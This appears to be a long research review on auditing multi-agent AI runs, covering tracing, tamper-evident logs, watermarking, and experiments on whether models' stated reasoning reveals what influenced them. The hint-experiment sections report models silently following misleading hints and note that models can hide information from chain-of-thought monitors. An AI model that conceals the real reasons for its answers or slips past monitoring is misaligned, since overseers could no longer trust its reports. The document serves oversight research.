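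Kube Agentic Networking proposes using each request's baggage to carry the identifiers of the agent and of the user who delegated authority to it. This helps the receiving company sort its records by customer, but every later program that receives the baggage also gets those identifiers, so the proposal allows the user's identifier to be disguised. An identifier in the baggage does not prove that the user authorised anything, and proving that requires a different kind of record.

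### Dropped identifiers

An identifier can also be lost because an older library ignores it, a gateway removes it, or a company starts a new tree for requests from outside so that outsiders cannot control its records. The store then holds two trees that both look complete.

A conversation identifier can link the separate trees from one run. Honeycomb, which sells a trace store, groups all trees whose spans share the attribute `gen_ai.conversation.id`. This grouping needs the attribute on every span in the conversation, but OpenTelemetry requires it only where it is available. The grouping shows that two trees belong to the same conversation but, unlike a parent link, doesn't show which step in one tree started the other. The reviewer has to work that out from the times and contents of the spans.

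### Sampling and retention

Storing every span is expensive, so operators often keep a random sample of runs. If the retailer and the feed operator each kept a quarter of their runs and chose independently, both would keep their half of a given run only one time in sixteen. OpenTelemetry can avoid this by passing the sampling threshold between programs in `tracestate`. Each program compares the threshold with the same random digits, so if both keep a quarter of their runs, they keep the same ones.

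That still loses three runs in four, and the choice comes too early to favour the important ones. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available for sampling when a span starts: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. The retailer cannot tell from these that a run will end in a proposal to move $20,000. It could wait until each run ends and keep every one that proposes a transfer, but it would have to hold all the spans until then. The feed operator would need to know which runs those were to keep its half of them, and it does not know what the retailer's agents recommended.

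OpenTelemetry leaves it to the operator to decide when to delete records, and deleting them too early can undo the benefit of good sampling. Suppose the retailer keeps spans for 90 days and the separately stored messages for 14. A reviewer who looks into the transfer after a month will find the whole tree of spans, but the messages it refers to will be gone. The retailer could prevent this by keeping messages from runs that moved money for as long as the spans, but it would then also hold any personal data in them for longer.

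### Redaction

Even when content recording is on, software may filter or shorten messages before storing them. Filters usually look for personal data, and a poorly designed one could mistake a sales count for a telephone number. Shortening can do more damage in the shoe case. If the sales file ended with the line "complete through Wednesday" and the software cut that line, the stored copy would show the 1,200 sales without the fact that explains them.

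Boyu Wang advises operators to decide what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it, and to write this policy before they turn on content recording. If the retailer also stores the days each total covers in separate attributes, as its rule for comparing totals requires, those days stay on record whatever happens to the message text. This protects only the facts the retailer knew in advance to store. A hash of the full message is a simpler safeguard, but it only lets a reviewer confirm that a copy found elsewhere matches the original.

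### Messages that are not text

All these remedies assume that the agents exchange something a person can read. Researchers have built systems in which one model instead passes another its internal vectors, the lists of numbers it computes between reading its input and writing its output. The receiving model continues from them as if it had done the reading itself, which saves the time of writing and reading a message. The two models usually have to be the same, or developers have to train a component that converts one model's vectors into the other's.

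If the retailer's agents worked this way, the tree would have the same structure. The reviewer would still see that the measurement agent ran and then the planning agent did, but there would be no message containing "$50" to capture.

The retailer could save the vectors and replay the run with new ones computed from the complete sales file, but vectors take up a lot of space. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers of two bytes each per layer needs about 131 kilobytes for every token. A message of 1,000 tokens would take 131 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes as text.

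The retailer could also require the measurement agent to write out its message in text alongside the vectors. That would give up much of the time saved, and the text would be a declared link, because the planning agent would act on the vectors and nothing guarantees that the text matches them.

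## The IETF draft on agent auditing: records that outsiders can check

A log is weak evidence when the company that keeps it has a reason to change it. Suppose the retailer moves the $20,000, loses sales and asks the feed operator for its record of Saturday's export. The operator may owe compensation if the export was incomplete, and it holds the only copy of the record. The same conflict of interest can arise inside the retailer if the team that runs the agents also keeps the log.

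*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example with three companies. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Any of the three agents could be at fault, and the user cannot tell which. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat the agent as untrusted and look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

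### The status of the draft

The document is an internet-draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Drafts are proposals and expire after six months at most. The first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, dates from May 2026. The current version, 01, dates from 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. It is an individual submission with the intended status "informational", so it would not become a standard even if published.

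*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request, made to the IETF in May, for a session to form a working group. Kühlewind argued that logs, tracing and authorisation systems each capture one part of what happened, and that nobody can join the parts across companies. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Rival proposals include *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, which defines its own audit records and a package of evidence for regulators.

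### From the user's intent to the action

The architecture has four types of audit record. Showing all four in the shoe case requires adding a buyer agent that changes the budgets on the advertising platform.

| Record | What it captures | In the shoe case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals | A manager asks for a budget proposal and later approves the transfer |
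| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | The approval allows the planning agent to move $20,000 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and within which limits | The planning agent lets the buyer agent make the change before noon |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it took effect | The platform cuts the video budget by $20,000 |

All four carry a shared identifier for the run and a reference to an earlier event. OpenTelemetry's spans are linked in a similar way, and Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest building on the same W3C header and adding identity, delegation and permissions. An auditor can start from the budget cut and work back through the buyer agent and the planning agent to the manager's approval and first request. Later agents can add themselves to the chain of delegation but may not remove or reorder earlier ones.

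Unlike PROV's *acted on behalf of*, a delegation record has fields for scope and constraints, such as an expiry time. A spending limit could go there too. The delegation chain covers only authority, so it would not reveal the two missing days of sales.

Each participant records its own part separately, so the platform logs the request it received regardless of what the agent logged. If the agent logged a transfer of $20,000 and the platform logged $25,000, an auditor with both records would see the conflict.

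The September version adds an option in which each agent stores its own records and sends them to the agent it is dealing with. The retailer would then hold the feed operator's record before any dispute began. Kühlewind and Birkholz caution that this requires more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would.

### Attestations and receipts

An attestation is evidence about the system that produced a record, such as which software was running and in what configuration. The weakest form is the agent's own signature. In a stronger form, a separate verifier checks evidence from the machine. The record contains the attestation or a reference to it. For the shoe retailer, an attestation could show that the feed operator ran its usual export program, but that program exported only three days of sales.

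A receipt comes from a transparency log, a list of signed records that its operator can extend but not rewrite unnoticed. The company that produced a record submits it, or just a hash of it, and gets the receipt in return. After that, nobody can credibly deny that the record existed with that content. Because a record can still be changed before it is registered, Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the company's systems, or as soon as the network allows. They don't assume that a single transparency log is trustworthy. A company that fears a compromised log can register with several and check that they agree.

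### A log with four entries

Suppose the retailer's log has these entries:

1. The video sales file arrives with 1,200 sales.
2. The measurement agent reports $50 a sale for video and $32 for search.
3. The planning agent recommends moving $20,000 to search.
4. A manager approves the transfer.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone changes 1,200 to 2,000 in entry 1, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 2. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 2, which no longer matches the copy in entry 3, and so on to the end. A company that controls the whole log can recompute every hash in a moment, and the new chain will pass the same check. An outsider can detect this only with a copy of the last hash from before the change.

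A single entry in a chain is also awkward to check. To check entry 2 against the last hash, the outsider needs entries 3 and 4 as well. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. In the diagram, "+" means placing two hashes side by side.

```
               root = hash(A + B)
              /                  \
     A = hash(h1 + h2)     B = hash(h3 + h4)
       /       \             /       \
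      h1       h2           h3       h4
      |        |            |        |
   entry 1  entry 2      entry 3  entry 4
```

Changing entry 1 changes h1, then A, then the root. The other entries' hashes and B stay the same, but the root no longer matches the one the transparency log signed.

An outsider who wants to check entry 3 needs that entry, the hashes h4 and A, and the signed root.

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
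2. Hash h3 together with h4 to get B.
3. Hash A together with B, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two match, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form, because finding a different entry with the same hash is practically impossible. The outsider has checked this without seeing the sales figures or the manager's name. Checking one entry in a log of a million takes only 20 such hashes.

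A hash can still reveal a short entry. If entry 4 could only be "approved" or "refused", the outsider could hash both words and see which one gives h4. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft of version 1.0, describes the logs of the Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks agents' actions against a company's rules. A basic entry must contain the time, the type of event, the agent, the action and the decision. The possible decisions are to allow the action, allow it with a warning, block it or pass it to a person. The shoe retailer's log would show that the measurement agent asked to read the sales feed and that the rules allowed it. The 1,200 sales would appear only if a developer had added them to an optional field.

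For entries in a hash chain, the toolkit computes the hash from nine fields, including the time, agent, action, additional data, outcome and previous hash, but not the approver's identity or the version of the rules. Someone could replace the manager's name in the approver field of entry 4 and the chain would still verify. Microsoft warns users not to rely on the approver and rules-version fields to detect tampering and plans to protect them in version 1.1. Until then, the retailer could also store the approver in the additional data, which the hash covers.

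The toolkit can also lose events. Logging must not hold up an agent, so governance events wait in a queue that holds 1,024 by default. When the queue is full, the software discards the oldest event. It has to count the discarded events, but a hash chain built from the remaining ones would still verify and show no gap.

### What a receipt would prove about the late feed

Suppose the feed operator signs a record containing the hash of Saturday's three-day file and registers the record at 06:05. On Monday the complete file replaces Saturday's, and the operator claims that the retailer had all five days from the start. If the retailer kept Saturday's file, anyone can hash it, match the hash to the signed record and check the receipt, so the operator can no longer deny having exported that file. Without the retailer's copy, the hash would show only that Saturday's file differed from Monday's.

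The operator's signature is needed to show where the file came from. If the retailer had registered the file without it, the receipt would prove only that the retailer had the file on Saturday. The receipt also shows only that the record existed by the time it was registered, not when it was created. This is enough to expose a record dated Saturday but registered on Tuesday.

A receipt, like a hash, does not show that the record is true. If the operator had signed "complete through Friday", the receipt would preserve a false statement. The preserved statement would help the retailer claim compensation, but a reviewer who took the receipt as a sign of accuracy would be more likely to approve the transfer.

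A receipt also doesn't prove that the log is complete. Removing a registered entry changes the root, but an entry that was never written leaves no trace in the log. The other side's records can reveal such gaps. For example, if the retailer logged a request and the operator has no matching entry, the auditor knows that an entry is missing, though not what it contained. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

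Companies may also have legitimate reasons to share less. Even if the transparency log holds only hashes, a registration reveals that an interaction took place and when. The identifiers that pass between companies reveal roughly how large a workflow is and who took part earlier. In advertising, a supplier could learn from them which of its competitors the retailer uses. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain of delegation at a company's boundary with an opaque code that only the sending company can resolve. An auditor then needs that company's help to read the chain.

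### When only the text survives

Sometimes there is no log left to check. For example, a company may have deleted the log of a run in which several agents wrote parts of a budget memo, leaving only the text that someone pasted into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes watermarking the text as the agents write it, using a different secret key for each agent to hide a signal in the words.

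A language model scores the possible next tokens before it picks one. The method shifts these scores slightly, in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the text just before. A single token reveals almost nothing, but over a longer passage the tokens that the key favours appear more often than they otherwise would. An auditor who holds all the keys can then assign the passages:

1. Score how well each token fits each agent's pattern.
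2. Average the scores over a window of 64 tokens and slide the window along the text.
3. Mark the places where the scores shift from one agent to another.
4. Assign each passage between two marks to the agent that fits it best.

Nian and colleagues tested this on text from four, five or six agents in three arrangements, with 484 samples for each combination. They compared it with older watermarks, also given one key per agent, and with GPT-5 mini, which had only the text. The table shows the share of tokens assigned to the right agent, with the range over the three arrangements.

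| Method | 4 agents | 5 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method | 86.3–86.7% | 83.2–85.1% | 81.8–83.0% |
| Best older watermark | 83.3–84.2% | 78.6–80.4% | 79.1–80.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6–32.1% | 24.9–25.9% | 19.2–21.1% |

GPT-5 mini did little better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four agents. The older watermarks came within a few points of the new method, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving each agent its own key. All the text came from one small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The signal caused no significant loss of accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics, but a small loss could have gone unnoticed with only 100 problems of each kind.

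In another test, Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from records of failed runs and used three methods to identify the agent at fault. The methods were right in at most 4.17% of cases without the signal and in 21.5% to 24.5% with it. The 4.17% figure is low partly by design, because every agent in the stripped records had the same name. With the names intact and no signal, the methods scored 35% to 54%, so the signal recovers only part of the accuracy lost by removing the names.

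Nian and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrase separately. The closest test was translation into another language and back. Translating through French lowered token accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, as did cutting the text short, while translating through Chinese lowered it by more than five. Replacing a tenth of the passages with text without the signal lowered it by 5.6 points. In all these tests the auditor knew where each passage began and ended, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rewriting weakens the signal, and they leave deliberate removal and forgery out of scope. Forgery matters in a dispute because anyone with an agent's key, including the auditor, could produce text that appears to come from that agent.

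The method also has to be in place before the agents write. It needs access to the model's scores for each token, which a company that rents a model over the internet often lacks.

In the shoe retailer's case, the sentence "search is cheaper per sale" is far shorter than the 64-token window, so the auditor could learn little from it alone. In a longer memo, the signal could show that the planning agent wrote the passage containing "$50", but not that the figure came from the measurement agent, because the planning agent's signal marks every word it writes, including a number it copied. The sales file has no signal because a database exported it.

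## The hint experiments: whether stated reasoning shows what moved the model

Even a complete, tamper-evident log proving that the planning agent wrote "search is cheaper per sale" would not prove that the cost per sale led the agent to favour search. Researchers test such statements by adding an input whose influence they can measure, then checking whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it.

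### How a hint experiment works

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-known hint experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers give the model a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with a hint pointing to one option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers then check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

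```
                      switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint
faithfulness rate  =  ----------------------------------------------
                          all switches to the hinted answer
```

A model that switched to the hinted answer 30 times and acknowledged the hint in 10 of those cases scores 33%. Some of the 30 switches might have happened without the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Chen and colleagues correct for this by assuming that chance switches are spread evenly across the other options. Suppose each question has four options and the model also switched 10 times to an option that was neither its first answer nor the hinted one. That is about five chance switches to each of the two such options, and presumably about five to the hinted option. The remaining 25 switches are attributed to the hint, so the score rises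 to 10 out of 25, or 40%.

The second run is a replay with one input changed. The researchers use it to infer a link from the hint to the answer, and compare that link with the one declared in the model's reasoning.

The shoe retailer could run the same test. Suppose the figures were complete, at $30 a sale for video and $32 for search, and the planning agent's instructions also contained the line "the finance director expects more money in search". If the agent favours search with that line and video without it, over enough replays to rule out chance, the line changed the recommendation. A stated reason that mentioned only the size of the search audience would omit the line's influence.

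### Rates in 2025 and 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When training made models exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

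Young then repeated the design on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases with a hint in the text, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of those cases.

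| Hint | What the model read | Switches | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
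| Unethical information | Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

A sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced too few switches to compare. The low rate for the consistency hint matters for agents because an agent with a memory often sees its own earlier conclusions. A planning agent that can see last week's recommendation to favour search has in effect received a consistency hint.

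The rates depend heavily on the scoring method. Young's second method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% for that hint when Claude did the scoring. The phrase search accepted any mention of the professor's belief, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on it. Reasoning that mentions the professor but supports the same answer on other grounds could therefore pass the phrase search and fail Claude's test. Young compared the automatic methods with each other but not with human labels, so the study doesn't show which is more accurate.

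This makes it hard to tell whether models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model explain the gap. Comparisons within his study are more reliable, since all the models faced the same hints and the same judge. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9%, against 74.8% for R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3%, against 56.3% for its predecessor QwQ-32B. But two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash scored only 39.7%. Model size explained almost none of the differences in scores.

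Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested eleven models from six families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They used 60 GPQA questions that each model could usually answer, so that a wrong answer was more likely to come from the hint than from ignorance. When a hint gave the wrong answer outright, every model followed the hint without mentioning it more often than it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. The 2025 finding still holds for newer models, but the effect varies so much that one model's rate is a poor predictor of another's.

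### Hints that take work to use

All these hints are easy to follow, since a model can read "the answer is B" and choose B without writing out any steps. Several researchers reply that stated reasoning should be more informative when the model needs the written steps to reach an answer.

Dhoot and Hao tested this with hints that the model had to decode. One hint was to number the letters from A = 0 and take the letter (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, which add up to 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hinted answer is C. Silent following fell to roughly the level without a hint, and the worst model exceeded that level by 5 points. When models did follow a coded hint, they usually wrote out the decoding.

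Dhoot and Hao give two possible explanations for the drop. Models may be unable to use a hard hint silently, or they may be less willing or able to follow one at all. In a further experiment, nearly every model decoded nearly every hint when it could write its steps, which makes a general inability to follow the hints less likely. The experiment also showed that difficulty depends on the model, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without written steps and most of the others could not. When models could have followed a hint silently, they did so in fewer than 30% of cases. However, nothing had pushed them to hide their reasoning, and Dhoot and Hao warn that this openness could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

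The largest test of the argument is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. It kept only problems that the model had failed all ten times, so a correct answer almost had to come from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to an email thread containing a riddle and an instruction to add four to its solution.

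METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the model could not use without writing out steps. The model plausibly hid both the steps and the clue in only three runs, and METR was not certain of those. METR also gave a second model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the reasoning without the clue, and asked it whether the first model had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not.

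Those rates make detection look more reliable than it would be in practice. If one run in a hundred used a clue, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones. METR also had to write a special prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly ignored them otherwise. That prompt could have made the models more open about using the clues.

METR's definition of an acceptable explanation matters even more for tracing. A run passed if the reasoning either acknowledged the clue or contained every major step from the clue to the answer. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims that it saw the multiplication in a dream, then works its way to 23. This passes because it includes the steps. A monitor looking for suspicious behaviour would probably notice something odd, but a reviewer trying to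 trace the 23 would learn how the model calculated it and be given a false source for the numbers. When METR required an explicit acknowledgement of the clue, the models often failed even on complex clues.

### Altering a step in the reasoning

While hint experiments test whether an input shows up in the reasoning, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the reasoning affects the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

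| Test, for the model Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy without changes | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more the written steps mattered. Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the school mathematics test and statements in the other two, so they checked whether the kind of change explained the pattern. It did not, since altered statements in school mathematics misled the model in 6.5% of cases, while altered numbers in a hard arithmetic task misled it in 64.5%. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and, more weakly, in a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, which followed fewer errors overall. All three models have nine billion parameters or fewer, so the exact rates may not carry over to the much larger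 models that companies use for planning.

Stated reasoning poses a problem for reviewers at both ends of the range. On an easy task it may look like an explanation but have had no effect on the answer, while on a hard task it does affect the answer, and so does any mistake in it. Jia and Mu point out that the step they altered resembles a wrong result that one agent passes to another. The planning agent's task, comparing $50 with $32, is easy, so the agent might well give the same recommendation if someone changed a line of its reasoning.

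### What the two sides disagree about

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that stated reasoning does not explain an answer unless a causal test confirms it. It grants that models may need written steps for hard problems, but a model may rely on those steps for one prompt and add them only for show on the next, so each kind of task needs its own check. It also cites experiments in which models did better on some tasks after producing meaningless filler such as rows of dots, so part of the benefit of writing out reasoning may come from the extra computation, whatever the words mean.

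Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. A model computes many things in parallel, so any account in sentences has to leave most of them out. They argue that the test treats such an omission as a false account. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, many of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, and for some models more than half were. Models also mentioned hints far more often when they were allowed to generate more text.

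The objection is a fair defence of the models' honesty, but it helps the reviewer less. A reviewer who wants to know which input changed a recommendation will search the stated reasoning for it. If the finance director's line isn't there, the search fails, even if every sentence in the text is true. The hint test measures how often such omissions happen. METR's results apply to a different task, monitoring, where someone has to notice that something is wrong and can investigate further.

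Even on a hard task, a model's stated reasoning may be incomplete. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that even when a model is shown to need its written steps, it may also have relied on things it didn't write down. Other experiments have found that models can hide information in reasoning that looks ordinary to a monitor.

A mention in the stated reasoning is therefore a useful lead. If the planning agent had written "the finance director expects this", the retailer would know which line to remove in a replay. A line that the reasoning doesn't mention may still have influenced the recommendation.

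### What a customer can read

The experiments on open-weight models used the full reasoning text. Companies that rent a model from a provider usually get less of it, and the visible answer is a poor substitute. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a second analysis of the same twelve models, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately for hint-related words. He counted 10,506 cases where the model followed a misleading hint.

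| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed two-thirds of the cases. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had hint-related words in its reasoning 93% of the time and in none of its 819 answers. But the word search is crude, because its list includes "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which long reasoning could easily contain without referring to the hint. The gap between reasoning and answers is probably real, given its size, but the 55.4% figure may be too high.

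Anthropic's customers never receive a model's full reasoning in readable form. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's current documentation, they can get a summary written by a different model. Recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, return an empty field by default unless the customer asks for the summary. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which only Anthropic's servers can read. The customer sends this copy back so that the model can continue the conversation. Some models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning as part of the answer.

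OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models describes a similar arrangement. Customers pay for the reasoning but can't see it, though software can pass it from one call to the next in encrypted form. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for the older o3 and o4-mini, gives safety as the reason for showing users only summaries. Google's Gemini models also return summaries. OpenAI lets people read the raw reasoning of its open-weight models, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules this out for its hosted models for now.

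A trace can hold only what the provider returns. If the retailer's planning agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 with the default settings, the retailer could record every message and still have no text of the reasoning. It would have to turn on summaries before the run. Even then, it would get one model's description of another model's account. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary could drop a detail like a brief mention of the finance director.

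The same limit applies to Dhoot and Hao, who could have read at most a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning. Part of the model's 38-point excess may therefore come from mentions of the hint that were missing from the summary, and an outsider can't tell how much.

A retailer that needs the full text for its records could run an open-weight model itself. It would then have the raw reasoning and could replay the same model years later, but the text would still be a declared link.

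### Citations

A citation is a declared link as well. Suppose the planning agent adds "source: measurement report, Saturday" to its recommendation. The reviewer can test this in three ways, and passing one test does not imply passing the others:

1. Open the report and confirm that it exists in the version the agent received.
2. Compare the claim with the report to see whether the report supports it.
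3. Replay the run without the report to see whether it influenced the claim.

Citation checks usually concentrate on the second test. Wang and colleagues note that researchers studying attribution mostly take the source as given, without asking how an agent obtained it. In the shoe case, a reviewer doing such a check would compare "video costs $50 a sale" with the measurement agent's message, find the same figure and approve the citation. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to treat the message as another claim, check it against the sales file, and then check that the file covers the days it should.

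A citation can also support a statement without showing where the agent got it. If the planning agent had cited the retailer's annual report for a correct statement about search, a reader would find that the report supports the statement, even if the agent had never opened the report during the run and had produced the statement from its training or from another agent's message.

Wang and colleagues suggest a middle category, the candidate link, for material that may have contributed to a claim when nobody has yet recorded whether it supports or invalidates the claim. A retailer could generate candidate links automatically from its logs and have people judge only those behind large transfers, which would cost far less than checking every citation.

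### Removing inputs, one at a time and together

Replaying a run tests an input's influence without relying on the model's own account. The simplest method is to remove one input and measure how often the recommendation changes, but this is unreliable when inputs act together.

Suppose the planning agent receives the measurement agent's message and a company rule to favour the channel with the lower cost per sale. The retailer replays the run many times with each combination of these two inputs and counts how often the agent recommends moving the $20,000 to search. The figures are invented.

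| Inputs present | Runs that recommend the transfer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Message only | 40% |
| Rule only | 20% |
| Both | 90% |

When both inputs are present, removing the message lowers the rate by 70 percentage points and removing the rule lowers it by 50. These drops add up to 120 points, although the two inputs together raised the rate by only 80. The message alone adds 30 points and the rule alone adds 10, so the other 40 appear only when both are present. Removing either input eliminates those 40 points, so adding the two drops counts them twice.

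Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, avoid the double counting. They average what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

```
message:  average of (40 - 10) and (90 - 20)  =  50 points
rule:     average of (20 - 10) and (90 - 40)  =  30 points
```

The two values add up to 80. Each input keeps its separate effect and gets half of the joint one.

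One-at-a-time removal can also understate an input's influence. If a dashboard showed the planning agent the same figures as the message, either one might be enough for a 90% rate. Removing either one alone would then change nothing, and a reviewer who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. If the rate fell to 10% with both removed, each would have a Shapley value of 40 points.

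Testing every combination of inputs takes many runs. Two inputs have four combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Each combination also needs repeated runs because the model's answers vary. With 100 runs per combination, a measured rate near 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points, and even two inputs take 400 runs. Sampling random orders of the inputs takes fewer runs but gives only an estimate. With twenty inputs, each order takes 21 runs, starting with no inputs and adding one at a time, so 200 orders take 4,200 runs. The additive model in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite needs even fewer runs, but it gives each sentence a single weight, so it cannot show which inputs worked only in combination.

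Some problems remain however many runs the retailer can afford.

- The reviewer has to decide what replaces a removed input. An empty message, a message without prices and last week's message may lead to different answers.
- The equal split of the joint effect is a convention. It does not establish that the message and the rule were equally responsible for those 40 points.
- The sales file and the message made from it are not independent. Removing the file changes the message too, so the reviewer should compare inputs to the same step.
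- The replays need the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn, and tools that cannot really move money.

Like deletion in ContextCite, the method misses absent data, such as the two days of sales, unless the reviewer thinks to add them as inputs. A reviewer can also apply the same calculation to agents instead of inputs, but using it to determine who caused a failure raises further problems.

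### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside a model while it works by using a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from the numbers the model computes internally. Boppana and colleagues, whose study Young describes, used probes to show that models often reach an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it. If the planning agent did this, the later part of its explanation would justify a choice it had already made.

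Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether Gemma would ignore an altered step, correct it or follow it. At first the probes were right 99.9% of the time. That fell to 75.0% when Jia and Mu labelled the training examples using a language model's judgements instead of keyword rules, because the probes had largely been learning a quirk of the original labels. Even an accurate probe may detect something that accompanies the behaviour without causing it, so Jia and Mu also tried to change the behaviour by shifting the model's internal numbers in the direction the probe had found. Shifting them in a single direction did not reliably change the behaviour in 11,556 attempts. Combining eight directions changed it in about a quarter of the cases where Gemma had followed the error.

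Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic developed, goes further and follows the intermediate results that lead to an output. Jia and Mu say it distinguishes a real calculation from an explanation made up afterwards, but is laborious and limited to individual examples. A specialist might apply it to one disputed recommendation, but could not apply it to every budget change an agent proposes.

These methods need access to the model's internal numbers, which the retailer would have with an open-weight model on its own computers but not with a rented one. They also cover only what happens inside the model. Even if a perfect reading of the planning agent confirmed that it compared $50 with $32 and chose the lower number, the reviewer would still have to trace the $50 back through the measurement agent to the feed.

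## Failure attribution: finding the agent and step that decided the outcome

Once someone suspects the $50 figure, they can easily trace it back to the feed. More often, a reviewer has only a bad outcome and a long log, and has to find where the run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. It means trying to find the agent and step that decided the result of the whole run, whereas tests of influence within one model are used to find which input changed an answer.

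In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed using language models for failure attribution. They also supplied a definition and a benchmark, Who&When, that later studies still use.

### The decisive error

An agent's mistake in a failed run counts as a decisive error if correcting that step, while keeping everything before it and letting the rest of the run follow from the correction, makes the run succeed. When several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one gets the label.

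```
Z(run) = 1 if the run fails, 0 if it succeeds

step t is decisive  if  Z(original run) = 1
                    and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

label  =  the earliest decisive step, and the agent that acted there
```

The test depends on what "let the rest follow" means. Zhang and colleagues correct the later actions too. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead define the test as rerunning the system from the corrected step, so the agents can make their later mistakes again.

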